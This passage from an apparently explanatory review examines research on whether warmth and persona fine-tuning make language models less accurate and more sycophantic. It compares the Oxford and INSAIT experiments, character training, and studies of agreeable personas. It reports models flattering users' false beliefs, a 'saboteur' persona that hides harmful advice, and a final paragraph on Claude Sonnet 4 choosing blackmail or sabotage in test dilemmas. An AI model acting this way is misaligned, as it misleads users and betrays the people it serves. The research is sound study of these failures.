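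### The checks

Scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly changed little after warmth training, which is evidence against general damage from fine-tuning as the explanation for the losses. On MMLU, Llama-8b fell from 63.8% to 55.2%, but Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b stayed level or improved slightly. GPT-4o slipped from 84.3% to 82.2%, which the paper treats as comparable performance, though the 95% intervals of the two scores don't overlap. On GSM8K, the largest fall was 2.7 points, for Mistral-Small. The models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as before.

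After warmth fine-tuning, Qwen-32b scored slightly better on MMLU, but its error rate on plain questions rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model apparently retained the knowledge but used it less well in free-form answers. The damage may not appear on MMLU because multiple-choice tests leave little room for warmth. A developer who relied on such tests would have missed it.

The warm models' shorter replies explain less than half a point of the 7.43-point rise in errors, because each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower.

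The most informative check is the cold control, for which the researchers trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and warm models did significantly worse than cold ones in 79% of the comparisons. The 2025 version gives detailed figures for two of the models. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

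| Model and context | Warm version | Cold version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b, plain question | −4.76 | +7.14 |
| Llama-70b, sad user | −11.45 | +4.35 |
| Llama-70b, sad user with false belief | −10.18 | +4.15 |
| Qwen-32b, plain question | −9.69 | −1.22 |
| Qwen-32b, sad user | −20.84 | −0.61 |
| Qwen-32b, sad user with false belief | −27.54 | −0.21 |

Qwen-32b's results are strong evidence that tone affects its accuracy. The warm and cold versions learned from the same conversations with the same settings, and only the warm one became much less accurate with sad users. Llama-70b's results are harder to interpret because more than half of the 11.9-point gap between its warm and cold versions on plain questions comes from the cold version improving on the original. Perhaps curt replies give the model fewer chances to make mistakes.

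The control has two gaps. The researchers did not train cold versions of Llama-8b or Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions. They also did not train a tone-neutral control. Shi and colleagues trained one for Llama-8b and two models from outside the Oxford study, and they attribute much of the damage to the training conversations themselves.

The researchers also tried to produce warmth without training, by giving Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o a system prompt with the instructions they had used for the warm rewriting. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. The published paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs. The 2025 version gives smaller figures, averaged over the four question sets. Qwen-32b lost 4.06 points on plain questions and at most 11.76 in any context.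 Llama-70b gained 4.44 points on plain questions, and its worst loss was 3.71.

Many companion characters are defined only by a prompt. This result suggests that a warm prompt can also reduce their accuracy, particularly when the user is mistaken, though the drop is likely to be smaller than with fine-tuning and there may be none.

### What the researchers left open

People usually ask a companion for personal advice, such as whether to forgive a friend or leave a job, and rarely for trivia. Answers to such questions can't be scored against known answers. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirmed users more often in personal advice scenarios where they should not have. They mention this in one sentence of the main paper and leave the details to its supplement, so it is a reason for further study more than a finding to rely on. If it holds up, it may matter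 more to companion users than the medical results do, because it concerns the kind of conversations they usually have.

The researchers say their figures could be too low or too high. They trained the models on ordinary chats, while a companion company might train on intimate and emotional ones, which could make the effect stronger. They also tested only questions with clear answers. But large developers use more elaborate training than imitation of warm replies, and may be able to protect accuracy while adding warmth. Real users may also seldom put a personal disclosure, a strong emotion and a factual question in the same message, in which case the 27-point result would rarely apply.

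The paper says that other definitions of warmth and sycophancy might give different results, and it doesn't claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy. It also leaves the cause open, but suggests that models may learn to link warmth with agreement from human conversation or from human raters.

The paper argues that the results still matter because many companion developers will keep using cheap fine-tuning of the kind it tested. This is plausible for small companies but less so for Anthropic or OpenAI, and the study doesn't test whether the warmth those two companies train into their own products causes the same loss of accuracy.

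### Whether newer models behave the same way

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on a model released in 2026. The five original models are now two years old, which is a long time in this field.

Shi and colleagues came closest to a replication. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made warm versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. All three scored between 2 and 9 points lower than their originals on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Another group therefore also found a loss of accuracy, though this does not settle its cause. None of these models dates from 2026, and the researchers warn that their results may not carry over to larger or more advanced ones. Cheung and Yang also reused the warm rewriting method, on four small models, but they measured safety, not factual accuracy.

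Newer models make fewer factual errors, which could make any loss of accuracy from warmth training harder to detect. If warmth training multiplied the odds of error by 1.53 in a model that gets 1% of questions wrong, its error rate would rise to about 1.5%. Detecting a change that small would take thousands of questions, or much harder ones. No evidence yet shows whether the multiplier stays the same in stronger models.

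Two studies of recent models offer less direct evidence, because neither trained a model to be warmer. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how six commercial models respond to a user's distress. Simulated users announced rash plans, such as quitting a job to write full-time on a side income of $75 a month. The facts and the number of messages stayed the same, but in one version the user also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. An AI judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each model encouraged the plan.

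Distress raised the average score from 18.6 to 31.5. The increase was significant for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8's score moved slightly toward caution, but the change was not significant. A score of 31.5 is still low, so the models were mostly discouraging even toward distressed users. But several recent models, as sold, gave distressed users different advice on the same facts. Because models vary this much before any persona training, a developer should measure how the original model responds to emotion before attributing a warm version's behavior to persona training.

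Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in longer simulated conversations where the user kept pressing. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately, so a kind reply that held to the facts could do well on both. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive. Current models still seem to have trouble being both honest and kind, at least when guided only by a prompt. The effect of warmth fine-tuning on their factual accuracy remains untested.

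## Whether warmth or the training data causes the loss

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute their warm models' extra errors to warmth. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues at the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the University of British Columbia published the most direct challenge to that conclusion. They write in their abstract that "warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is."

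Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training material and the tasks it is tested on. Fine-tuning doesn't protect abilities that the example replies don't use, so a model trained on long, casual chats may get worse at short exam questions, whatever the chats' tone. If this happened in the Oxford experiment, a developer could keep the warmth and avoid the errors by choosing better training data.

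Warmth and the training data probably each explain different results. The training data accounts for most of the loss that Shi and colleagues found on plain questions in small models, but it does not explain well what happened in the Oxford experiment when users were sad.

### The same conversations in three tones

Shi and colleagues started with 93,561 ShareGPT chats and sorted them into the same six groups that the Oxford team had used. They took 2,667 from each group and removed 132 that lacked either questions or replies. That left 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many as in the Oxford experiment. They prepared three versions:

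- **Original tone:** the replies as ChatGPT wrote them.
- **Warm:** every reply rewritten with the Oxford team's warmth instructions.
- **Adaptive:** every reply rewritten in a tone that suits the topic. Facts, math and code got a direct tone, users' mistakes a firm one, medical and other high-stakes questions a professional one, and personal troubles a warm one.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on each version. All three have about 8 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so they are less varied than they appear.

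The table gives the change in score from the original model, in percentage points, for the tone-neutral control and the warm model. The last row, MASK, tests honesty under pressure. It establishes what a model believes, then pushes it to contradict that belief, for example by asking for a persuasive article claiming that NASA faked the moon landing.

| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen3, neutral | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
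|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the three factual tests in the top rows, the tone-neutral models lost an average of 6.3 points, the warm models 5.9, and the adaptive models 5.8. Changing the tone made almost no difference to the average, which is the best evidence in the paper for its main claim. The most striking case is DeepSeek on TriviaQA, which lost 14 points with no change of tone and only 5 with warmth.

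Warmth may still have lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more than the neutral ones. But Shi and colleagues give no margins of error, and 4 points is close to the smallest difference that a 500-question test can reliably detect.

I would not rely on Llama's large 14-point fall on GSM8K as evidence, because the baseline is oddly low. The original Llama solved only 39% of the problems when Shi and colleagues told it to answer directly and concisely. Ibrahim and colleagues, who let the same model write out its working, measured 77.1% on the same test. A model's score under Shi and colleagues' instruction may depend mostly on whether it writes out its working anyway, so the fall need not mean that Llama got worse at math.

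The tone-neutral control shows that something other than warmth did harm, but not that distribution shift was responsible. ShareGPT replies come from early versions of ChatGPT, and teaching a newer model to imitate an older one could make it worse even on well-matched tasks. Shi and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of these results than in their abstract, and conclude that both the mismatch and the choice of tone contributed.

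### Training on the tested tasks

To check their explanation, Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. It included practice questions from GSM8K and MedQA, 800 mental-health conversations, and examples of users pushing mistaken opinions. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one with the tone adapted to each source.

The factual losses nearly disappeared. Across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the warm models lost an average of 0.6 points and the adaptive models lost 1.9. Practice on similar questions cannot fully explain this, because the training set contained nothing from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA. On its face, this method makes models warmer without making them less accurate.

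That reading has two problems. The new set was less than a third the size of the old one, so the models had less training overall, which usually does less damage. More seriously, the models may not have become much warmer. Shi and colleagues measured empathy with CounselBench, in which an AI judge rates replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. Warm training on the ShareGPT conversations had raised Llama's rating by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Warm training on the new set raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen3's by 0.39. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to the narrowness of CounselBench, which has only 100 distinct questions, but models that showed little or no gain in empathy are still weak evidence that warmth is harmless.

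The MASK results are harder to square with the claim that warmth is not to blame:

| Model | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training for uniform warmth lowered honesty scores in all three models, using training data chosen to avoid a mismatch. MASK has only 125 questions, so if the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% margin on each difference would be 11 to 12 points. Llama's drop of 23 points is well outside that margin, DeepSeek's is borderline, and Qwen3's could be due to chance.

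This experiment has no tone-neutral version, so it is unknown how much honesty the models would have lost without the warmth. The adaptive models are the closest to a control. They were trained on the same user messages and scored higher than the warm models in all three cases. Adaptive models trained on ShareGPT also scored higher than their warm counterparts. Tone therefore seems to affect honesty under pressure. It is less clear whether warmth reduces honesty or a firm tone increases it, because the warm ShareGPT models were more honest than the tone-neutral ones.

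### Adaptive tone as a remedy

Shi and colleagues recommend training a model to match its tone to the task. In the 4,803-example set, about 40% of the replies were direct, 15% firm, 29% professional and 17% warm.

The benefits were uneven. Llama still simply sided with the user on 90.4% of opinion questions, down from 96.3%. Qwen3 gained 20 points on MASK. But Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 43% to 32%, and Qwen3's share of safe replies to risky prompts fell from 93% to 85%. The uniformly warm models did at least as well as the adaptive ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA.

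One example in the paper shows how a direct tone can fail. A user asked which charity was founded in London in 1961 after an article called "The Forgotten Prisoners" appeared in *The Observer*. The warm DeepSeek model and the adaptive model both correctly named Amnesty International. The warm model's reply was short, but the adaptive model added a wrong publication date and wrongly said the article was about prisoners in Northern Ireland. A test that checks only the final answer would mark both replies correct.

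The remedy also fits a general assistant better than a companion. Shi and colleagues assigned tones by the source of each example, so a medical question got a professional tone and a personal one got a warm tone. A companion's user may describe a frightening symptom and a lonely evening in the same message. Switching to a clinical tone halfway through the reply might protect accuracy but somewhat weaken the steady persona the user came for. Shi and colleagues suggest that future work choose the tone for each message.

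### Warmth from prompts and reinforcement learning

A system prompt changes a model's manner without training, so a loss of accuracy caused by a prompt cannot come from a mismatch in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Four ranged from a plain instruction to be accurate and concise up to one that made emotional connection the highest priority. One was the Oxford team's warmth prompt, and three asked for warmth only where appropriate.

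GPT-4o-mini's GSM8K score fell with each increase in warmth, from 91.5% to 86.1%, and to 84.6% with the Oxford prompt. Llama's results were more extreme and less consistent. The table compares Llama's scores under three of the prompts.

| Test | Plain prompt | Oxford warmth prompt | Warmth with accuracy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74.3% | 57.9% | 79.9% |
| MedQA | 55.0% | 42.6% | 61.4% |
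| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | 43.4% | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| TriviaQA | 66.4% | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 39.0% | 64.6% | 33.3% |
| CounselBench (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.77 |

The Oxford prompt halved Llama's accuracy on Medical-o1. This counts against the claim that warmth is not the root cause, because Llama had no new training that could have caused the loss. The prompt's length is probably not the cause, since the prompt in the last column also runs to several sentences and did not produce a similar loss. Some of the loss on the two multiple-choice tests could come from a chatty model failing to answer in the required format, but this is a less likely explanation for Medical-o1, where an AI judge grades written answers.

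Llama's gain on GSM8K probably has little to do with warmth. Shi and colleagues think the detailed prompt helped the model organize its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on Medical-o1 with the Oxford prompt than without it. A warm prompt can reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

The prompt with accuracy rules includes an instruction never to agree with incorrect claims in order to be supportive. It protected factual accuracy in both models, but they lost most of the empathy. Llama kept about a quarter of the CounselBench gain that the Oxford prompt had produced, and GPT-4o-mini kept about a sixth.

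Shi and colleagues also made one attempt at reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote eight replies to each of a set of emotional messages, and a separate judge model scored how well each reply understood the user, expressed care and met an unspoken need. The reward also included marks for general quality and a penalty for length. After 500 steps, the results were:

- CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92.
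- TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%.
- MASK fell from 0.26 to 0.20.
- TruthfulQA and GSM8K did not change, and MedQA rose by 2 points.

This was a single run with no control, and the researchers call it preliminary. The training messages were all emotional and most of the tests were not, so distribution shift could explain these losses as well as warmth could.

### Why the two controls disagree

The Oxford team's cold models were also trained on ShareGPT conversations, yet they did about as well as the originals or better. If those conversations damage a model, the cold models should also have done worse. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

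| | Oxford | INSAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | Three, all about 8 billion parameters |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Adjustments to the weights | About 200 | About 500 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 |
| Control replies | Rewritten to be curt | Original ChatGPT replies |
| Scoring of factual tests | Free text, marked by an AI judge | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |

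**Amount of training.** Shi and colleagues made about two and a half times as many training updates as the Oxford team, at twice the learning rate, which by a crude measure is roughly five times as much training. Their models were also smaller than all but one of the Oxford team's, and small models may be easier to damage. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies. Its warm version lost 0.25 points on plain questions in the Oxford study, but an average of 6 points on the three factual tests in Shi and colleagues' study, where the tone-neutral version also lost 4.3. Heavier training is a natural explanation for the difference between the studies.

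**Rewriting.** The tone-neutral models imitated old ChatGPT replies, while the warm and cold models imitated fresh rewrites. Rewriting might have tidied up poor replies and improved the models that learned from them. Let *r* be the effect of rewriting on the error rate, alongside *d* for the conversations, *w* for warmth and *k* for coldness. The changes in error rate are then:

- *d* + *r* + *w* for the warm model
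- *d* + *r* + *k* for the cold control
- *d* for the tone-neutral control

Subtracting the tone-neutral result from the warm one gives *r* + *w*. If rewriting reduced errors, *r* would be negative and could hide harm from warmth.

The adaptive models help check this, because they also learned from rewritten replies, with a direct tone for factual questions. They lost 5.8 points on the factual tests, compared with 6.3 for the tone-neutral models. So rewriting probably didn't help much, and the small effect of warmth on these tests is probably real.

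The Oxford team's warm models lost little accuracy on multiple-choice questions but did worse when they answered in their own words. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, so they could have missed the same weakness. Their Medical-o1 results are evidence against this, because that test uses written answers and warm training on ShareGPT lowered scores by at most 2 points more than tone-neutral training did.

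The two teams also mean different things by sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a model would accept a false answer. Shi and colleagues checked whether the model picked the user's side on 900 questions about philosophy, politics and language research, many with no agreed answer. The original models already did so at least 93% of the time, which left almost no room for warmth to increase that rate. Shi and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence for or against Ibrahim and colleagues' finding on false beliefs.

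### Emotional users

The studies seem to contradict each other most sharply on emotion. In the Oxford experiment, sadness widened the gap between warm and original models, but Shi and colleagues found that emotional remarks often made models more honest.

The EmoFact test contains 13,312 emotional versions of 1,664 questions from ten test sets. Each version adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after the question. The test was run on the original Llama and DeepSeek models and on the versions trained with the 4,803 task-aligned examples.

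Emotional remarks raised MASK honesty by 5 to 24 points in all six models but lowered Medical-o1 accuracy in five of them. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes responded to a medical question by referring the user to crisis support. The warm Llama's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%.

The position of the remark mattered a great deal. For the original Llama:

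| Test | Change with remark before the question | Change with remark after the question |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | −1 | +24 |
| Medical-o1 | −1 | −26 |

Distraction could explain both the drop in medical accuracy and part of the gain in honesty. If a message ends in despair, the model may respond to the despair and neglect the task. On a medical question, that counts as a wrong answer. On MASK, a model that never writes the article about the moon landing hasn't contradicted its beliefs, so it may score as honest. The Oxford team always put the statement of feeling at the start of the message, where it hardly affected the original Llama on either test.

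A fair comparison of the studies looks at whether emotion hurt the warm models more than the originals. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA together, emotion lowered the warm Llama's score by 2 points more than the original's, and it did not change the gap between the warm and original DeepSeek. In the Oxford study, sadness lowered the warm Llama-8b's score by almost 13 points more than the original's. The studies therefore found effects in the same direction but of very different sizes.

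The training may explain much of this. The models tested on EmoFact had been trained on mental-health conversations and had gained little warmth, whereas the Oxford models had been trained to be warm on ordinary chats. Shi and colleagues did not test their ShareGPT-trained models on EmoFact, although these are the closest match to the Oxford models and the only ones with a tone-neutral control. So neither team tested a tone-neutral model on emotional users, the case that matters most for companions.

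The Oxford team's cold control is the best evidence on that case so far. With sad users, the warm Qwen-32b lost about 20 points more than the cold one. Distribution shift could explain that gap only if curt replies cancelled almost all of the damage from the conversations. That is possible, but warmth is a much simpler explanation.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would train one model separately on four versions of the same conversations: the original replies, a rewrite in the original tone, a warm rewrite and a cold rewrite. A single model should do all the rewriting. Both teams lack the rewrite in the original tone. Training on it changes the error rate by *d* + *r*, so subtracting that change from the change caused by the warm rewrite leaves only *w*.

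The researchers would need to keep the amount of training equal and repeat each run several times, since two runs on the same data can differ. They would also need to ask every question with and without a sad remark, and score both free-text and multiple-choice answers. Running all of these tests on an 8-billion-parameter model and a much larger one, at both teams' training settings, would show whether model size or heavy training explains the disagreement.

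A much smaller experiment could settle the most important part of this question. Someone could train Qwen-32b on the Oxford team's conversations with the original replies, using the Oxford settings, and give it the questions from sad users. The original model got 81.6% of these right and the warm one 60.8%. The new model should score about 61% if the conversations caused the loss, and near 80% if warmth did. A few hundred questions would clearly show a difference that large.

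Both teams have released their data and code, so an outside group could run this version on a few graphics processors. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from it, and the Oxford team does not appear to have published a reply to Shi and colleagues.

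## Results for other personas and other training methods

The Oxford and INSAIT teams disagree about one trait, warmth, and mostly about models trained to imitate rewritten replies. Companion developers also want candid, sarcastic or devoted characters, and they can create them in other ways. Results so far vary with the trait, the training method and the model, so they don't show that every persona makes a model less accurate. Some character training has made models behave better. However, researchers have mostly not tested these other personas and methods on factual questions from sad users, the situation in which warm models did worst.

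### Training a character from a written description

Anthropic and OpenAI train characters into their assistants but don't publish the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version of the process. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in three stages:

1. **A constitution.** The researchers described each persona in about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
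2. **Preference training.** They gave the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it answer a set of messages in character. The small model answered the same messages without any instructions. For each message, training treated the in-character reply as the better of the two.
3. **Self-written reflection.** The partly trained model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as Wikipedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it to imitate all 12,000 texts.

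The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate scoring system. For a preferred reply *c* and a rejected reply *r*, training tries to reduce

−log σ( β [ log ( *P*<sub>new</sub>(*c*) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(*c*) ) − log ( *P*<sub>new</sub>(*r*) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(*r*) ) ] )

*P*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, *P*<sub>old</sub> is that reply's probability before this stage of training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the in-character reply gains more probability than the plain one. The setting β, which was 0.1 here, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Warmth fine-tuning only gives a model replies to copy, whereas DPO also gives it replies to avoid.

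The third stage is meant to fill in details that ten statements leave out. In one text from this stage, a Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

**Staying in character.** The researchers added instructions to 500 messages telling the models to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used a classifier, a small model trained to recognize the 11 personas, to check whether the persona was still visible. Personas set by a system prompt broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Adding an activation direction worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The trained personas held up best on average.

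In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model then had to answer "Tell me more." The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models with only preference training and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models that also went through the reflection stage.

Maiya and colleagues call this property robustness, but it is a kind of consistency and has little to do with security. Most companion users would welcome it, but it could also be a problem, because a user who asks a devoted companion to drop the persona and speak frankly may only get more devotion. The method also works for bad characters. One of the 11 personas is a saboteur that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

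**General ability.** The researchers ran five standard tests on three of the personas: the saboteur, a "loving" persona that validates feelings, and a "flourishing" persona that tells hard truths for humanity's good. They conclude that character training doesn't degrade ability, except in the saboteur. The table shows the percentage-point change from the original model on the two tests most relevant to factual reliability.

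| Persona | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | TruthfulQA, Gemma | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loving | −0.5 | −7.3 | +2.7 | −2.1 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Flourishing | −3.0 | −6.8 | +0.6 | −3.3 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Saboteur | −11.8 | −19.1 | −8.1 | −13.5 | −0.6 | −3.8 |

The results for Llama and Gemma mostly support the researchers' conclusion, but those for Qwen do not. Qwen's losses of about 7 points on TruthfulQA are roughly twice the 95% margin of error of a little over 3 points. On MMLU, the margin is about 9 points if the two scores are independent, so that test could easily have missed a real loss of 3 points.

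Warmth is an unlikely cause of Qwen's loss, because the persona that tells hard truths lost almost as much as the gentle one. The two personas shared a teacher model, a training method and many of the training messages, and any of these could be responsible. A control trained the same way without a persona would help separate these possible causes, but the paper doesn't include one. Qwen-32b, from the same Qwen 2.5 family, also had the largest losses in the Oxford experiment with sad users. Two models are too few to show that the family is unusually fragile, but a developer building on it should take the possibility seriously.

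The saboteur's low scores are expected, since its constitution tells it to give plausible but misleading information. The Qwen saboteur lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than 1 point on MMLU. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore very weak evidence that a persona's answers are still trustworthy.

None of the main experiments tests sycophancy directly or puts a factual question in an emotional message. One of the 11 personas is openly sycophantic, but the benchmark results don't cover it. On all five tests, including TruthfulQA, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers, so the model never wrote a reply. The tests could therefore miss a weakness that appears mostly in free-form answers, as it did in the Oxford experiment.

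The closest thing to a sycophancy test is a measure of which traits a model prefers to show. The researchers offered each model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. An AI judge then inferred the choice from the reply. Repeating this 25,000 times produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The flourishing persona had a weaker preference for sycophancy than the loving one, but choosing a trait from a pair is very different from contradicting an unhappy user.

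Training also made the three models more similar. The correlation between their rankings averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. So the same constitution produced much the same character in all three models, but its side effects differed, with Qwen's TruthfulQA score falling by 7 points and Gemma's rising slightly.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Maiya and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

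### Agreeable characters

In personality psychology, agreeableness is a tendency to trust people, help them and avoid conflict. It is a common trait in companion AIs and an obvious possible cause of sycophancy. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested this link with 275 characters defined by system prompts. The characters ranged from a private equity partner who strips failing manufacturers of their assets to a monk who prays all day for the relief of suffering.

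The researchers used 13 open models with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each model first rated every character on 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, which gave the character an agreeableness score from 0 to 1. The model then played the character and responded to 4,950 messages that stated an opinion and asked for agreement, such as a claim that schools should abolish grades. The sycophancy score is the average over these responses, with full agreement counted as 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement as 0.5, and full disagreement as 0.

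In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. But in those 9 models, the average character agreed less than the model did with no character. The table shows sycophancy scores for six of the 13 models, including two of the four that did not follow the pattern.

| Model | No character | Less agreeable half of characters | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
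| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. One compares characters with each other, and the other compares them with the model's default manner. Giving Llama a character lowered its score from 0.36 to an average of 0.05, and choosing a more agreeable character won back only a little of that. The line that Shah and colleagues fitted to Llama's results is

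sycophancy = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

Even a character with the maximum agreeableness of 1 would score 0.24 on this line, still well below 0.36.

The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy in Llama was 0.87, but the two halves of Llama's characters differ by only 8 points on a 100-point scale. A correlation measures how regularly one quantity rises with another, not how much it rises. The paper's abstract reports a standardized effect of 2.33 for SmolLM3, but its detailed results give 0.46 for that model and no more than 1.28 for any other. The smaller figures are the ones to use.

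Shah and colleagues suggest that a model agrees less when playing a character because an explicit persona anchors its behavior. A simpler explanation is that characters have opinions. For example, a private equity partner has reasons to reject a complaint about the rich that a generic assistant lacks.

If that is right, less agreement doesn't mean more honesty. Llama's average score of 0.05 means its characters flatly disagreed with at least 90% of the opinions they heard. A companion that objects to nearly everything its user says would be tiresome, and no more truthful than one that always agrees. The researchers deliberately chose debatable opinions, so their scores measure how much the characters agreed but can't show whether they sacrificed truth to do so.

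Of the four exceptions, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whatever character it played. Yi 6B barely distinguished the characters' personalities, so it could hardly show an effect of agreeableness. Gemma 3 1B and GPT-OSS 20B showed weak to moderate effects in the opposite direction. GPT-OSS was the largest model in the study, but one model isn't enough to show that size offers protection, and the study included no large commercial model.

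The 275 characters included a trauma-informed therapist, but the test questions had no right answers, so the results cannot show whether telling a model that it is a therapist or a physician makes its advice more accurate. Such a prompt adds no medical knowledge to the model's weights, so at best it helps the model use what it already has. It could still make users trust the answers more, which is a good reason to test expert characters on medical questions with checkable answers.

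### Whether a result carries over to another model

The same constitution affected Qwen and Gemma differently, and the same characters affected Llama and GPT-OSS differently. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether persona effects measured in one model can predict those in another.

The study tested seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to be an assistant. It changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as age or tolerance for risk, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between two answers, A and B. It covered 57 attributes and three kinds of question: opinions, decisions and social judgments.

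Let *x* be the effect of an attribute in the base version and *y* the effect in the trained one. The simplest prediction is that training turns every persona effect up or down by the same factor *g*:

*y* ≈ *g* *x*

The alternative is a separate factor for each of the 171 combinations of attribute and kind of question. Training affected these combinations unevenly. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effect in 157 of them but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question.

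The researchers scored predictions on 45 new questions with

*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ*y*²

where *ŷ* is the predicted effect. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect at all scores 0. For OLMo-3, the model's own 171 factors improved the score by 3.1 points out of 100 over the single factor. When the researchers kept the pattern of factors from another model and adjusted only its overall strength, the score was 1.8 points worse than with the single factor, on average. Across all 42 ways of lending one model's pattern to another, the borrowed pattern did worse than the single factor 40 times, and the difference was statistically significant in 29.

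Using another model's persona effects directly, without the base version, gave a typical *Q*² of 0.47, compared with between 0.62 and 0.79 for scaling the model's own base effects. So a developer who knows how a persona changed one model has a rough idea of how it will change the next, but will often be wrong about which traits matter most.

Even within the same model, reusing measured effects after rewording the prompt gave worse predictions than measuring them again. This held for all six models tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt hurt predictions less. In base models, an attribute had only 2 to 10% of its standalone effect when it was one line in a full character profile. Companion characters usually have long profiles, so a developer may learn little about the finished character by testing a trait alone.

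This study measured forced choices between two answers, not accuracy, and a loss of accuracy might transfer between models more or less readily than a shift of opinion. Its results are still a reason not to sell a persona on one model after testing it only on another.

Earlier training is one reason the same persona training can produce different results. Before the usual fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification, a text that describes how a model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents covered. A companion company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't know what the earlier training contained.

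### Reasons, examples and feedback

Character training can also make a model behave better. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic researchers tested the company's own models on fictional dilemmas in which a model, acting alone with access to tools, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

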